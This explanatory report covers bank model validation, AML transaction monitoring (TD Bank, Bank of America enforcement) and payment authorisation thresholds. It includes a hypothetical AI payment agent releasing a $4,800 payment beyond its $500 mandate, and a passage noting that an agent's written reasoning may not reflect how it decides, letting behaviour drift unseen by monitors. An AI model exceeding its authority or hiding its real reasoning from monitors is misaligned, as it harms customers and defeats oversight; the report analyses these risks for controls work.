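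These figures can reveal that a model depends on something absurd. If blank device fields added 0.30 to thousands of scores, the validator would have found a data problem that good average recall could hide. Even when the figures accurately explain how the model reached 0.83, they don't show that the payment is fraudulent, that a new payee causes fraud, or that the developers were right to give the payee so much weight. When two inputs usually move together, such as the age of an account and the number of past payments, different versions of the method can split their contribution to the score differently.

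US supervisors treat explainability partly as a legal matter. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that under the OCC's November framework, examiners test explainability by whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale that satisfies duties such as sending adverse action notices, which tell applicants why they were refused credit. Shapley values may help a bank write these notices, but staff still have to turn the numbers into true and specific reasons.

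Explanations of a model's decisions can also become outdated when the model changes. In an experiment on credit data reported in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026), a routine model refresh moved an applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the lending threshold. An auditor with only the refreshed model could not reproduce the original refusal, and the new model's explanation did not account for it. A bank that wants to defend old decisions therefore needs the old model and the old inputs, and a stored explanation is a poor substitute for either.

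### Limits on use and approval

Banks usually turn the validator's findings into limits on a model's use. A bank might allow the fraud model to score transfers from personal accounts but not business payrolls, because the test data contained few payrolls. It might also forbid anyone to treat the score as a probability. The Federal Reserve recommends more analysis before a bank extends a model to a new use.

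A committee or a senior model-risk officer typically then approves the model. The approval record shows which version the bank accepted, its approved use, its unresolved weaknesses and the monitoring plan. Approval normally comes before first use, but SR 26-2 allows for urgent cases, in which a bank uses the model before validation is complete, tells the people who rely on it about its limitations and adds controls. During a sudden wave of fraud, for example, the hypothetical bank might let an unvalidated model hold payments for an analyst to review but not refuse them.

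### Monitoring and the population stability index

After approval, the bank has to check that the evidence still applies. The best check is to repeat the outcomes analysis, but fraud reports arrive late. Banks therefore also watch for changes in the model's inputs and scores, which they can measure the same day. A standard measure is the population stability index (PSI). The analyst sorts cases into bins and compares each bin's share of recent cases (the actual share) with its share in the development data (the expected share):

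PSI = sum over bins of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the hypothetical bank runs a promotion that attracts many new customers, and it calculates the index for the age of the paying customer's account:

| Age of account | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than five years | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.50) = 0.022 |
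| One to five years | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Less than one year | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20) = 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

No bin can contribute a negative amount, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. Many analysts treat a PSI below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a major shift, so they would consider 0.063 stable. These cut-offs are conventions, and SR 26-2 mentions neither them nor the index. They also don't adjust for sample size. Chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09 with ten bins and 100 recent cases, but almost nothing with a million payments. The 0.063 here therefore reflects a real change in the customers, whether or not it harms the model.

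The index can miss the change that matters most, a change in fraud. If fraudsters moved from new accounts to old ones, so that all 100 of the day's frauds switched from the bottom row of the table to the top, the model's recall could collapse. But those 100 payments are only 0.01% of the total, so the switch by itself would produce a PSI of less than 0.0000001. Such an index is good at detecting changes in the customer base but nearly useless for changes in rare fraud, which the bank has to detect by waiting for outcomes or investigating cases by hand.

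### Revalidation and vendor models

If a model's performance falls outside the bank's thresholds, the bank can recalibrate the model, rebuild it or apply an overlay, which is a manual adjustment to the output. An overlay might add 0.10 to the score of any payment to an account opened in the past week. A change of this size needs fresh validation, though not always in full. For an overlay, the validator might only repeat the outcomes analysis. A retrained model also needs new data checks, and if the model is put to a new use, such as scoring card purchases, the validator must reassess its conceptual soundness.

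US supervisors no longer set a timetable for model validation, and the OCC had begun to relax its approach before SR 26-2. ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025) reports that the agency promised not to give a bank negative feedback solely because of how often or how widely it validated its models. A sensible bank will still revalidate a model after a major change, because the earlier tests were run on a version it no longer uses.

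Many banks buy their fraud scores, and a vendor may keep its code, training data and method secret. Sullivan & Cromwell describe the 2026 expectations for vendor models as streamlined, but the bank still has to understand the model's design, development data and performance as far as it can. The bank's own staff or an outside firm can validate the model. The strongest evidence comes from running it on the bank's own past payments, because a vendor's claim of 80% recall may have been measured on card fraud at other banks. If the vendor customises the model, the bank should document and evaluate the adjustments. It should also monitor the results, so it needs to know when the vendor changes the model.

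### Why agents strain the method

These steps suit a model that takes in a known set of fields and returns a number, but they suit the agent in the payments queue much less well. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) point out in *Recursive Governance* that an agent given the same task twice may call different tools in a different order. The agent makes a partly random choice at every step of its reasoning, so a successful test is evidence only about the paths it took.

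An agent can take too many possible paths to test them all. For their highest-risk agents, Narayanan and Nagaraj propose, among other checks, collecting at least 500 distinct samples of the agent's reasoning as a baseline for later monitoring. If a validator also used 500 runs as a safety test and found no wrongful release, the true rate could still, by a standard statistical rule, be as high as about 0.6% (3 ÷ 500, at 95% confidence). That would be about 30 wrongful releases a day on 5,080 held payments. Even this estimate assumes that the test cases resemble the live ones, which is doubtful if criminals are trying to deceive the agent.

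Tool calls create failures that a score for the final answer would not catch. The agent might correctly release a legitimate payment without looking up the builder, but the same shortcut would let a fraudulent payment through. The cause of a failure may also lie outside the language model. If a manager adds "clear small payments quickly" to the agent's prompt (its written instructions), the agent may behave differently even though the model has not changed. Staff may not think of this edit as a model change, so they may not tell the validators.

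The provider of the language model can also update it on its own schedule, so the bank may be running a system it never tested. Han argues that fixing the version number doesn't preserve the complete environment in which a hosted model ran. He also warns against treating repeatable results as proof of quality. For example, an agent that released every held payment would score perfectly on a consistency test. In one of his studies, on real credit applications, a system could be perfectly reproducible and yet have lost the ability to tell one case from another.

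### Proposals for validating agents

One response is to test an agent in smaller parts. Szpruch, Sudjianto and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services*, propose that banks validate "capabilities", AI components that each carry out a clearly specified set of actions with defined permissions, constraints and evidence requirements. Looking up a company in the register could be one capability and releasing a held payment another. If the bank's supplier-onboarding agent uses the same register lookup, validators can pool the test results from both agents instead of starting again.

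Szpruch and colleagues add a check on the whole sequence of actions, because individually sound parts can still run in the wrong order. They record each run as a series of states and actions, (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T). In the payment example, s₀ might be "on hold, payee unchecked", a₀ the register lookup and s₁ "on hold, payee found". The bank can then write a rule that allows release only from a state in which the agent has found the payee and any necessary approval exists. A validator can check recorded runs against this rule without judging whether the agent's reasoning sounds sensible.

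Many firms use a second language model to check the first. Szpruch and colleagues argue that such a checker tends to judge whether an answer is plausible, so it can miss errors that are fluently written. If an agent wrote that an invoice for $8,400 matched a payment of $4,800, a second language model might accept the sentence, while one line of ordinary code would reject it. Their argument is strongest for amounts, limits and required approvals. It is weaker for questions such as whether an invoice looks forged, because nobody can write an exact rule for them.

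Pooling also has a limit. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) accept that shared results can reduce the cost of testing, but they want separate evidence for each combination of capabilities, because the parts can fail together in ways that they do not fail alone. For instance, the register lookup might return a company with a similar name, and a release step that had passed its tests with correct lookups would then send the money to that company. Szpruch is also a co-author of this paper, and Hsu formerly headed the OCC as Acting Comptroller of the Currency.

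A working draft circulated for comment proposes an alternative unit of validation, the deployed agent, including its model version, tools, credentials and controls. The bank makes a claim that a test could disprove, stating how independently the agent works, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and what contains it. A bank could first assert the claim from its own documents, then test it in its own environment, and finally have an independent assessor repeat the tests. Failing a minimum safety requirement would block the claim regardless of the agent's average performance. New tools, wider credentials or a model update could void or narrow the claim. Banks would have to find out whether they can retest as often as their providers make changes.

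Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their method in a simulation. They built an inventory of 17 imaginary agents and recorded which ones relied on others. When one of the highest-risk agents failed validation, the system blocked the six agents that depended on it, directly or through others, and left the remaining ten running. Because they designed the rule to block dependent agents, this result shows that the method works as intended, but not that real failures spread along the recorded links. If a bank forgot to record a link, the method would not protect it from failures that spread through that link.

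Their results on monitoring are more informative. The system compares an agent's written reasoning in use with its reasoning during validation and flags the agent if they drift apart. When Narayanan and Nagaraj set the alarm limit by a common method, which compares two halves of the baseline sample, the system wrongly flagged about 90% of the highest-risk agents that had not changed. They traced this to sample size, which also affects fixed cut-offs for the PSI. After they calculated the limit to match the test used in operation, the system flagged every agent whose reasoning had drifted and none of the validated agents that had stayed the same. However, the drift was simulated, and the method relies on the written reasoning accurately recording how the agent decides. Han notes that a plausible explanation may not reflect the real process, in which case an agent could change its behaviour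 while its written reasoning stayed much the same.

### The OCC's model-risk extensions

The OCC (2026) wrote a framework for its examiners that includes a component called "Model Risk Management Extensions". The framework uses the term "super intelligence", which is the US government's new official term for AI and doesn't refer to how capable a system is. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC intends the framework to supplement banks' existing model-risk practices rather than create a separate regime.

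Most importantly for validators, Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough when its outputs vary, or when model updates, prompts or third parties can change its behaviour. All of these conditions apply to the agent in the payments queue. The OCC has separate components on performance monitoring and testing. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists payment agents and systems that release fraud holds among the uses that may receive closer attention, and the hypothetical bank's agent is both.

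The OCC also suggests ways to make an agent testable. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that a bank may document an agent's permitted use in terms it can test, before deployment and again after a material change. For example, a validator can check "May release a held payment of up to $500 if the payee's name matches the register, and must otherwise pass the case to an analyst", but "Helps with held payments" is too vague. The bank may treat any action outside the permitted use as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable, which is close to the aim of the check on sequences that Szpruch and colleagues propose.

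The OCC is less strict about methods than Szpruch and colleagues. Greenberg Traurig report that the framework's testing options include red-teaming, in which people try to make the system misbehave, and using one language model to evaluate another. The two positions are compatible if a bank uses the second model for matters of judgement and ordinary code to check facts such as amounts. Neither the research nor the supervisory guidance offers an agreed number of test runs that is enough for an agent.

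### Where validation stops

The hypothetical bank cannot tell from the validation file whether the $4,800 payment to the builder is one of the 80 frauds among the day's 5,080 alerts, or whether an agent's next action will be correct. A validator might establish, with great effort, that an agent wrongly releases no more than one held payment in 1,000, which would be a good reason to let it work on the queue. That result would not authorise the agent to release any particular payment, or recover the money if the release was a mistake.

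Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, make a related argument mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They express an agent's expected harm as the probability of a harmful action, multiplied by its severity and by how far the damage spreads. Validation can help a bank estimate the probability, but they prove that only prevention can keep the worst losses from irreversible harm within a strict limit. Their numerical examples are illustrative, and the proof assumes that later review cannot intercept the action, which makes the conclusion less surprising than it sounds. That assumption does fit a payment that a fraudster has already withdrawn in cash. The bank needed a control that could refuse that payment before the money left, however well the model had done in its tests.

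## How transaction monitoring detects suspicious activity

Banks monitor completed transactions to find and report customers who may be laundering money or committing other crimes. The Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-money-laundering (AML) law, requires this. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, enforces the Act and receives the reports.

Real-time fraud scoring mainly protects the customer who is sending a payment. In anti-money-laundering (AML) monitoring, the customer may be the criminal, and the evidence is often a pattern that takes weeks to form. The bank also learns much less about its mistakes in AML monitoring, because fraud victims usually complain eventually, while successful laundering produces no such complaints.

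### From a transaction to a report

The monitoring system needs a record of each completed transaction, including the amount, the accounts and a code for the type of transaction, such as a wire or a cheque. It also needs what the bank knows about the customer, such as her occupation and the activity she expects on the account. Comparing the two can reveal activity that does not fit the customer. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) against TD Bank describes a supposed heating and air-conditioning company that had declared annual revenue of at most $500,000. More than $3.5 million passed through its accounts in nine months, with signs of human trafficking, and TD Bank reported the activity only after law enforcement asked about it.

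The system then applies scenarios, which are rules that each describe one suspicious pattern. For the nineteen customers who each sent a little under $5,000 to the same new account, a suitable scenario might raise an alert when at least ten customers send money to one new account within 14 days and the total reaches $50,000. If each customer sends $4,900, the eleventh payment brings the total to $53,900 and triggers the alert.

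Some banks add machine learning to these rules. One kind of model learns from past cases which alerts tend to lead to a report, and the bank can use its scores to decide which alerts analysts read first. Another kind flags accounts whose activity differs from that of similar customers, which may reveal patterns the rules don't cover.

An analyst first reviews each alert and closes it if there is an innocent explanation, such as the new account belonging to a school that is collecting money for a trip. Otherwise the alert becomes a case, and an investigator examines the account's history, the people behind it and any linked accounts. Cases can also start when bank staff notice suspicious activity themselves. One TD Bank employee spotted activity linked to possible human trafficking. It had raised no automatic alert, even though some of it was months old.

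If the suspicion holds up, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR). US banks must file one for transactions totalling at least $5,000 if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is evading reporting rules, or that the activity makes no sense for that customer and has no reasonable explanation. The nineteen payments of $4,900 are each below this amount, but they total $93,100. The bank generally has 30 calendar days to file from when it first detects facts that may justify a report, and up to 30 more if it has not identified a suspect.

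That deadline doesn't normally start with the automatic alert, because someone has to review the activity before the bank has such facts. A long queue of unread alerts can therefore delay reports for months. In 2018, TD Bank had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts. When a senior executive raised concerns the following year, the global head of AML responded in part by looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor".

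Filing a SAR does not freeze the customer's money or oblige the bank to close the account. The bank can instead restrict the account or watch it more closely, but it needs to do something. Between 2018 and 2021, TD Bank customers received more than $5 billion while requests from the bank's own AML staff to close their accounts were pending.

### How banks estimate what they miss

Validators can calculate a fraud model's recall because they know which payments turned out to be fraudulent. To do the same for AML monitoring, they would need to know how many of the bank's customers are laundering money. Even a SAR records only a suspicion, and the authorities may never tell the bank whether the suspicion was right. Banks therefore tend to track the share of alerts that lead to SARs. This is a form of precision, and doesn't cover activity that never raised an alert.

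Banks can estimate how much suspicious activity they miss just below a scenario's threshold by investigating a sample from that range. Suppose that last year the $50,000 scenario raised 2,000 alerts, of which 200 led to SARs. Another 6,000 groups of payments fitted the pattern but totalled between $30,000 and $50,000, so they raised no alert. The bank picks 300 of these groups at random and mixes them into the ordinary queue, so that investigators can't tell them apart from alerts. If investigators find that six of the 300 (2%) deserve a SAR, the bank can estimate that it missed about 120 in that range (2% of 6,000).

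Because the sample contained only six positive cases, the plausible number of missed groups ranges from about 45 to about 260. The scenario's estimated recall for totals above $30,000 is 63% (200 ÷ 320), with a plausible range of 43% to 82%. A larger sample would narrow these ranges but would require more investigations.

The bank then has to decide whether to lower the threshold. At $30,000, it would investigate 6,000 more alerts a year to file about 120 more SARs, or 50 investigations for each extra SAR, compared with ten at present. It might accept the extra work, or it might sample again to see whether the missed cases are mostly close to $50,000. If they are, a threshold of $40,000 would catch most of them with far fewer alerts.

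Even a careful sample measures only one scenario's recall within one range. It would miss a scheme that used five customers instead of ten, or a pattern for which the bank has no scenario, so the bank's overall recall would remain unknown.

Machine learning doesn't solve the problem of missed suspicious activity, because a model trained on investigators' past decisions learns mostly from activity that the old monitoring scenarios flagged. If its developers label everything else as legitimate, they train it to miss what those scenarios missed. A vendor might claim that its model produces 40% fewer alerts without losing a single suspicious activity report (SAR). This could be true of the SARs the bank already files, even if the model still misses every scheme that the old scenarios missed.

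A fairer test would run both systems on the same months of data. Investigators would then review random samples of the activity that only one system flagged, without knowing which system flagged it, and of the activity that neither flagged. Only the unflagged sample can reveal what both systems missed, but learning from it takes the most work because nearly everything in it will be legitimate.

### Bank of America's threshold

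Enforcement cases against Bank of America provide figures from a system that relied on risk scores. The published accounts describe weights and thresholds, not a particular machine learning method, but a bank that uses a machine learning score must also choose a threshold. InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* reports that Merrill investigated groups of related events only if they scored 20 or more. The firm's analyses had shown since at least April 2020 that some groups scoring below 20 would have led to suspicious activity reports (SARs). Merrill and its parent did not change the threshold until December 2023.

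Bank of America's validators repeatedly reported badly calibrated risk weights and SARs missed below the threshold, according to Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026). In 2021 the bank nonetheless reduced its risk weights overall, describing the change as "case load reduction" with a "permissible" loss of SARs. For most of the period it had set no objective limit on how many reportable cases it was prepared to miss. Accepting some loss is not unreasonable in itself, since any threshold misses some cases, but the bank seems to have decided how much to accept based on how many investigators it had.

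After Bank of America adjusted its transaction-monitoring settings, it found nearly 8,900 suspicious activity reports that it should have filed, covering about $4 billion, according to FinCEN's order as reported in UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations* (2026). The bank expected the new settings to add about 16,000 investigations a month and require 750 more employees.

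The OCC found that Bank of America filed no SAR for between 18% and 44% of potentially suspicious activity, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *AML Regulatory Roundup* (2026). This range reflects more than the scoring system's errors, because the OCC also blamed a shortage of investigators for the cases the system opened. In October 2026, FinCEN and the OCC fined the bank about $1.2 billion, according to The Straits Times' *US fines Bank of America US$1.2b for anti-money laundering violations*.

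### Model guidance and anti-money-laundering law

SR 26-2 probably covers a statistical model that scores alerts, but not a fixed rule such as the $50,000 scenario. The Bank Secrecy Act covers the whole monitoring programme, including both. It requires internal controls, independent testing, a responsible officer, staff training and continuing checks on customers, so a bank that removes the scenario from its model inventory still has to test it.

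The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021), which the agencies withdrew in April 2026, explained how model-risk management and AML compliance fitted together. Each bank could decide whether an AML system was a model and which team should oversee it. The agencies did not expect a bank to test the same system twice, once as a model and once for AML compliance. They recognised that AML models generally favour coverage over efficiency and that validators may have no outcomes to test them against. A bank could make less significant changes without revalidating the model, which helps it respond when criminals change their methods.

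Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the agencies did not replace this statement, so AML models that meet the new definition now come under the general guidance. The practical loss is probably modest, because the statement was never binding and SR 26-2 is flexible enough to allow most of what the statement allowed. But a compliance officer who wants to change a model quickly or avoid duplicate testing can no longer cite a document that explicitly allows it.

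New York has more specific requirements. Part 504 of its financial regulations, in force since 2017, applies to state-chartered banks, New York branches of foreign banks, and licensed money transmitters and cheque cashers. Its requirements apply whether or not a monitoring scenario counts as a model. Firms must base their monitoring on a risk assessment, document their scenarios and thresholds, and test the programme from end to end, including whether transactions carry the right codes and whether data pass completely and accurately from their source into the monitoring system. Every year, the board or a senior officer must certify compliance to the state's Department of Financial Services.

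In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed a federal rule that would separate failures in the design of an AML programme from failures in its operation. Once a bank had properly established its programme, its regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it. They would also have to consult FinCEN before any significant action, according to Debevoise's *From Check-the-Box to Effectiveness* (2026). Mondaq reports that other banking agencies made a parallel proposal, which the Federal Reserve did not join. FinCEN's rule was still a proposal in September 2026, according to American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026), and any final version would take effect a year after FinCEN issues it.

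### The transactions TD Bank did not monitor

In October 2024, TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money-laundering conspiracy violations. The Department of Justice found that 92% of its transaction volume had gone unmonitored between 1 January 2018 and 12 April 2024. The unmonitored transactions were worth about $18.3 trillion. FinCEN, which examined the period from at least 2012 to May 2024, set out the gaps by type:

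| Type of transaction | What FinCEN found |
|---|---|
| Domestic transfers through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), such as wages and bill payments | The system lacked the codes it needed to monitor 98% of them |
| Other electronic funds transfers | About half unmonitored, including international debit card purchases |
| Cheques, money orders and similar instruments | Nearly all unmonitored |
| Payments through apps such as Venmo and PayPal | More than $100 billion without appropriate monitoring |
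| Payments through Zelle, a service for sending money between bank accounts | Monitored, but mostly with unsuitable scenarios |

The bank installed its monitoring system in 2008 with some of the vendor's standard scenarios, without considering whether they suited its products and risks. In 2012, AML employees proposed a scenario for domestic ACH transfers, but a senior manager rejected it. An internal assessment in 2017 recorded that the bank was not actively monitoring these transfers. Later assessments wrongly recorded that the system covered ACH transfers, when it covered only the small share that were international. The error persisted because nobody traced the bank's transaction types into the system to see which ones it covered.

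TD Bank did monitor the Zelle payments, but with a scenario designed for wires. The scenario raised an alert only when an account received at least $10,000 in two or more transfers over five business days. Zelle limited transfers to $2,500 a day and $10,000 in any 30 days, so a single sender could trigger an alert only by sending the full 30-day limit within five business days. Staff asked for scenarios specific to Zelle, but in late 2021 managers called new scenario development "regrettable spend" unless it was absolutely required. Sampling below the threshold could have exposed the weakness, because the payments were in the data.

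Sampling could not have exposed the ACH gap. If the hypothetical bank's system never received the nineteen payments, its $50,000 scenario would raise no alert, just as if no crime had taken place. The sample of 300 groups would come from the same incomplete data, so the estimate of 120 missed cases would not change. A validator could still find the scenario and its threshold sound, and a better machine learning model would also miss the payments.

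To find this kind of gap, a bank counts the transactions of each type in its ledger and compares the totals with those in the monitoring system. If the ledger contains 1,000,000 payments for the day and the monitoring system received 940,000, the bank has to trace the other 60,000. TD Bank did not carry out a mapping exercise until 2023, when it was preparing to replace its system. One presentation to executives showed that the new system would cover $220 billion more in transactions each month, an increase of 123%. The executives did not tell regulators or add controls until a regulator became aware of the gaps.

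TD Bank agreed to pay about $3.1 billion, according to ABA Banking Journal's *TD Bank agrees to pay $3.1 billion to resolve AML allegations* (2024). The main parts were a $1.8 billion resolution with the Department of Justice, a $1.3 billion penalty from FinCEN and a $450 million penalty from the OCC (2024). These add up to more than $3.1 billion because the authorities credited some payments against more than one penalty. The OCC also capped the bank's assets, according to whistleblower.law's *TD Bank…and Money Laundromat*. According to FinCEN, the bank had failed to file SARs on thousands of suspicious transactions worth about $1.5 billion.

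Under the rule that FinCEN proposed in 2026, the exclusion of ACH transfers would probably count as a design failure, and the backlog of 70,000 alerts as an operational failure. The proposed limits on supervisors would then protect a bank with a backlog more than one that had left out whole types of transaction. The distinction won't always be clear, because a programme's written policy could cover ACH transfers while a faulty data feed left them out.

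UBS Financial Services had similar gaps. Legal 500's *AML Compliance Failures* (2026) reports that FinCEN fined the firm $125 million in August 2026. According to Troutman, more than 50,000 foreign-currency wires worth over $10 billion went unmonitored because of weaknesses that an order had already identified in 2018.

### Where monitoring stops

In the example of the nineteen customers, more than $50,000 had left before the scenario could raise its first alert. A faster system might help the bank stop the remaining eight payments, but not the first ten, because those did not yet meet the scenario's conditions.

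Monitoring is also designed to detect crime by customers and the people they deal with, so it is a poor way to supervise an AI agent. Suppose the hypothetical bank allows its payment agent to release held payments of up to $500, and the agent releases the $4,800 payment to the builder. The customer and the builder are both honest. The monitoring system receives a record of one ordinary payment to a new payee, just as it would if an analyst had approved it. It raises no alert, although the agent has exceeded its authority by $4,300.

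The bank could record which person or agent released each payment and add a monitoring scenario that compares the amount with the agent's mandate. This new control would find a breach only after the money had gone. Existing scenarios might catch an agent's mistakes indirectly, for instance if it released dozens of payments to the same criminal account. But the alert would be about the account, and an investigator looking for money laundering would have no particular reason to ask whether the agent had been allowed to release the payments.

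## How payments are authorised before they are sent

Monitoring finds a bad payment only after the money has gone, so a bank that wants to stop one has to do it at the gates. Some gates apply fixed rules and others use a model. Banks arrange them in different orders, but a typical sequence is:

| Gate | What the bank checks | Fixed rule or model |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Whether the person is the customer | Mostly fixed rules, though face and fingerprint recognition use models |
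| Account entitlement | Whether she may pay from this account | Fixed rule |
| Amount and frequency limits | Whether the payment would exceed a limit | Fixed rule |
| Second approval | Whether another authorised person has agreed | Fixed rule that calls for a person's decision |
| Payee-name check | Whether the name fits the account number | Name matching, by rules or a model |
| Sanctions screening | Whether either party is on a sanctions list | Name matching, by rules or a model |
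| Fraud score | How likely the payment is to be fraudulent | Model |
| Release, hold or refusal | What to do about the score | Fixed thresholds applied to the model's score |

### Identity, permission and limits

Banks in the European Union must generally apply strong customer authentication to electronic payments. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), this means checking at least two of three kinds of evidence: something the customer knows (such as a password), something she has (such as her phone) and something she is (such as her fingerprint). The bank must block her, at least temporarily, after no more than five failed attempts in a row.

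For a remote payment, the bank must also tie the authentication code to the amount and payee she agreed to. If malicious software then swapped the builder's account number for another, the code would become invalid. But if a fraudster gave her the wrong account number before she approved the payment, the bank would tie the code to the fraudster's account.

The bank must also check whether an authenticated user may pay from a particular account. A company might let an employee view its account but not pay from it, and the holders of a joint account might both have to agree to a payment. The bank looks this up in its record of permissions, which can be out of date. If a company forgets to tell its bank that a bookkeeper has left, the bookkeeper will still pass this check.

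Payment limits can fail when payments arrive together. Suppose a customer with a $10,000 daily limit has already sent $4,000 today and sends two more payments of $4,000 at the same moment. If the bank checks both before it records either, each payment appears to bring the total to only $8,000, so both pass and the customer sends $12,000. To prevent this, the bank has to reserve the money in the same step as the check.

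Companies often require a second approval for large payments. If the requirement starts at $10,000, an employee could split a $27,000 payment into three of $9,000, so the bank needs to add up recent payments to the same payee. The second approver adds little protection if she relies on the same forged invoice as the first.

### Checks on names

Since 9 October 2025, *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) has required euro-area banks to offer a payee-name check for transfers in euros. Before the customer authorises a transfer, her bank asks the payee's bank whether the name she typed matches the name on the account. If the two almost match, her bank shows her the account holder's name. If they don't match, it warns her that the money may go to someone else. The Regulation has no numerical test for "almost", so one matching system could count "Novak Building" as almost matching "Novak Builders Ltd"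 while another doesn't.

The law makes this check a soft block, meaning the bank must let the customer go ahead despite the warning. If a payment goes to the wrong account because the bank failed to check properly, the bank must refund it, but the bank is not liable if it checked properly and the customer ignored the warning. A match confirms only who holds the account, so a fraudster who uses an account in his own name and gives the victim that name will pass the check.

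Sanctions screening compares names with lists of people and companies whose assets governments have frozen. A confirmed match blocks the payment outright. Most alerts are false because many people share a name with someone on a list, so an analyst has to compare details such as dates of birth. Validators can test the matching method by misspelling listed names and counting how many the software still finds. They also have to test whether the software searches the whole list.

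### Deriving the fraud threshold

Suppose a British bank can only release a payment or block it. Releasing a fraudulent payment costs L, and blocking a legitimate one costs C, which includes the customer's inconvenience, the calls to the helpline and the chance that she moves to another bank. If the probability of fraud is p, releasing the payment has an expected cost of p × L, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. The bank should block the payment when

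p × L > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C ÷ (L + C)

If a missed fraud costs £2,000 (L) and a wrongly blocked payment costs £10 (C), the bank should block any payment whose probability of fraud is above 10 ÷ 2,010, or about 0.5%. It should therefore block even a payment that has a 99% chance of being legitimate, because one missed fraud costs as much as 200 wrongly blocked payments.

The loss, L, usually depends on the payment amount. If C stays at £10 and L equals the payment, the threshold is about 17% for a £50 payment and 0.2% for a £4,800 payment. A bank that applies a 0.5% threshold to both will block too many small payments and release too many large ones.

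The threshold also depends on whose losses the bank counts. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from credit-transfer fraud in the European Economic Area in 2024, according to figures from European authorities in The Paypers' *What PSD3 and PSR change for fraud prevention* (2026). If a bank counted only the remaining 15% of a £2,000 loss, L would be £300 and the threshold would rise to 3.2%. The bank would then release payments more than six times as risky as before. A law that makes banks refund victims can therefore change which payments a bank releases, even if the bank doesn't retrain its model.

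### How a miscalibrated score moves the decision

The formula uses the real probability of fraud, but the hypothetical bank's scores overstate it because the training data included only one in 500 legitimate payments. The bank therefore has to convert the threshold into a score. At the threshold, the real odds of fraud are C ÷ L, or 0.005 to 1. Multiplying by 500 gives odds of 2.5 to 1 in the training data, which is a score of 2.5 ÷ 3.5, or about 0.71. With these costs, the bank's lower threshold of 0.70 would be almost exactly right.

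A manager who mistook the score for a probability might instead set the gate at 0.005. The bank would then block payments with a real fraud risk of only 0.001%, a tenth of the average. Staff would notice quickly, because the queue would fill with ordinary payments.

Smaller errors are harder to notice. Suppose the developers recalibrate the model, but the new scores are half the true probabilities. A gate set at 0.5% would then block only payments with a true risk above 1%, though the threshold would still look correct on the fraud-operations team's screen. The gate would let through a payment with a true risk of 0.8%, at an expected cost of £16, compared with £9.92 for blocking it. Letting through a thousand such payments a day would cost the bank about £6,000 more than blocking them.

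Model validators and the gate's owner need information from each other. Validators need to know the threshold so that they can test calibration near 0.5%, where the decision changes. How well the model estimates a 50% risk is irrelevant to this gate, since the bank would block those payments anyway. The gate's owner needs to know when a new version of the model changes what the scores mean.

The formula can also test a manager's choice. When the manager at the hypothetical bank raised the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85, the real risk of fraud at the threshold rose from about 0.5% to 1.1%. If a missed fraud costs £2,000, the change makes sense only if blocking a legitimate payment costs about £23. Someone should ask the manager whether he believes it costs that much or raised the threshold only to shorten the queue.

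### Release, hold or refuse

Most banks can also hold a payment for review, which requires two thresholds. Suppose a review costs £5, and analysts stop 80% of the frauds they see and release every legitimate payment. The expected costs are then:

| Action | Expected cost | Cheapest when the fraud risk is |
|---|---|---|
| Release | £2,000 × p | Below 0.31% |
| Hold for review | £5 + £400 × p | From 0.31% to 1.2% |
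| Refuse | £10 × (1 − p) | Above 1.2% |

These figures depend on how well the analysts work. If they were overloaded and stopped only 40% of frauds, holding a payment would never be the cheapest choice. The bank would do better to release or refuse each payment automatically, though it might do better still to hire more analysts.

### Skipping authentication for low-risk payments

Authentication interrupts the customer, so the EU lets payment providers skip it in some cases, such as payments to someone the customer has already listed as trusted. An exemption with stricter conditions covers remote payments that the provider rates as low-risk based on its own risk analysis. To use it, the provider must have a low enough fraud rate, and the payment must be small enough and show no warning signs.

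The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type over 90 days. It includes payments that customers authenticated and frauds where the provider recovered the money. A provider with a lower rate may exempt larger payments:

| Largest payment it may exempt | Maximum fraud rate for card payments | Maximum fraud rate for credit transfers |
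|---|---|---|
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |

For example, a provider with €10 billion of remote credit transfers and €900,000 of fraud has a fraud rate of 0.009%, so it may exempt transfers of up to €250. If a single authenticated fraud of €200,000 raised the total to €1.1 million, the rate would rise to 0.011% and the provider would have to tell its supervisor immediately. If the rate stayed above the limit for two consecutive quarters, the provider would lose the exemption for transfers between €100 and €250 until it had kept the rate within the limit for a full quarter.

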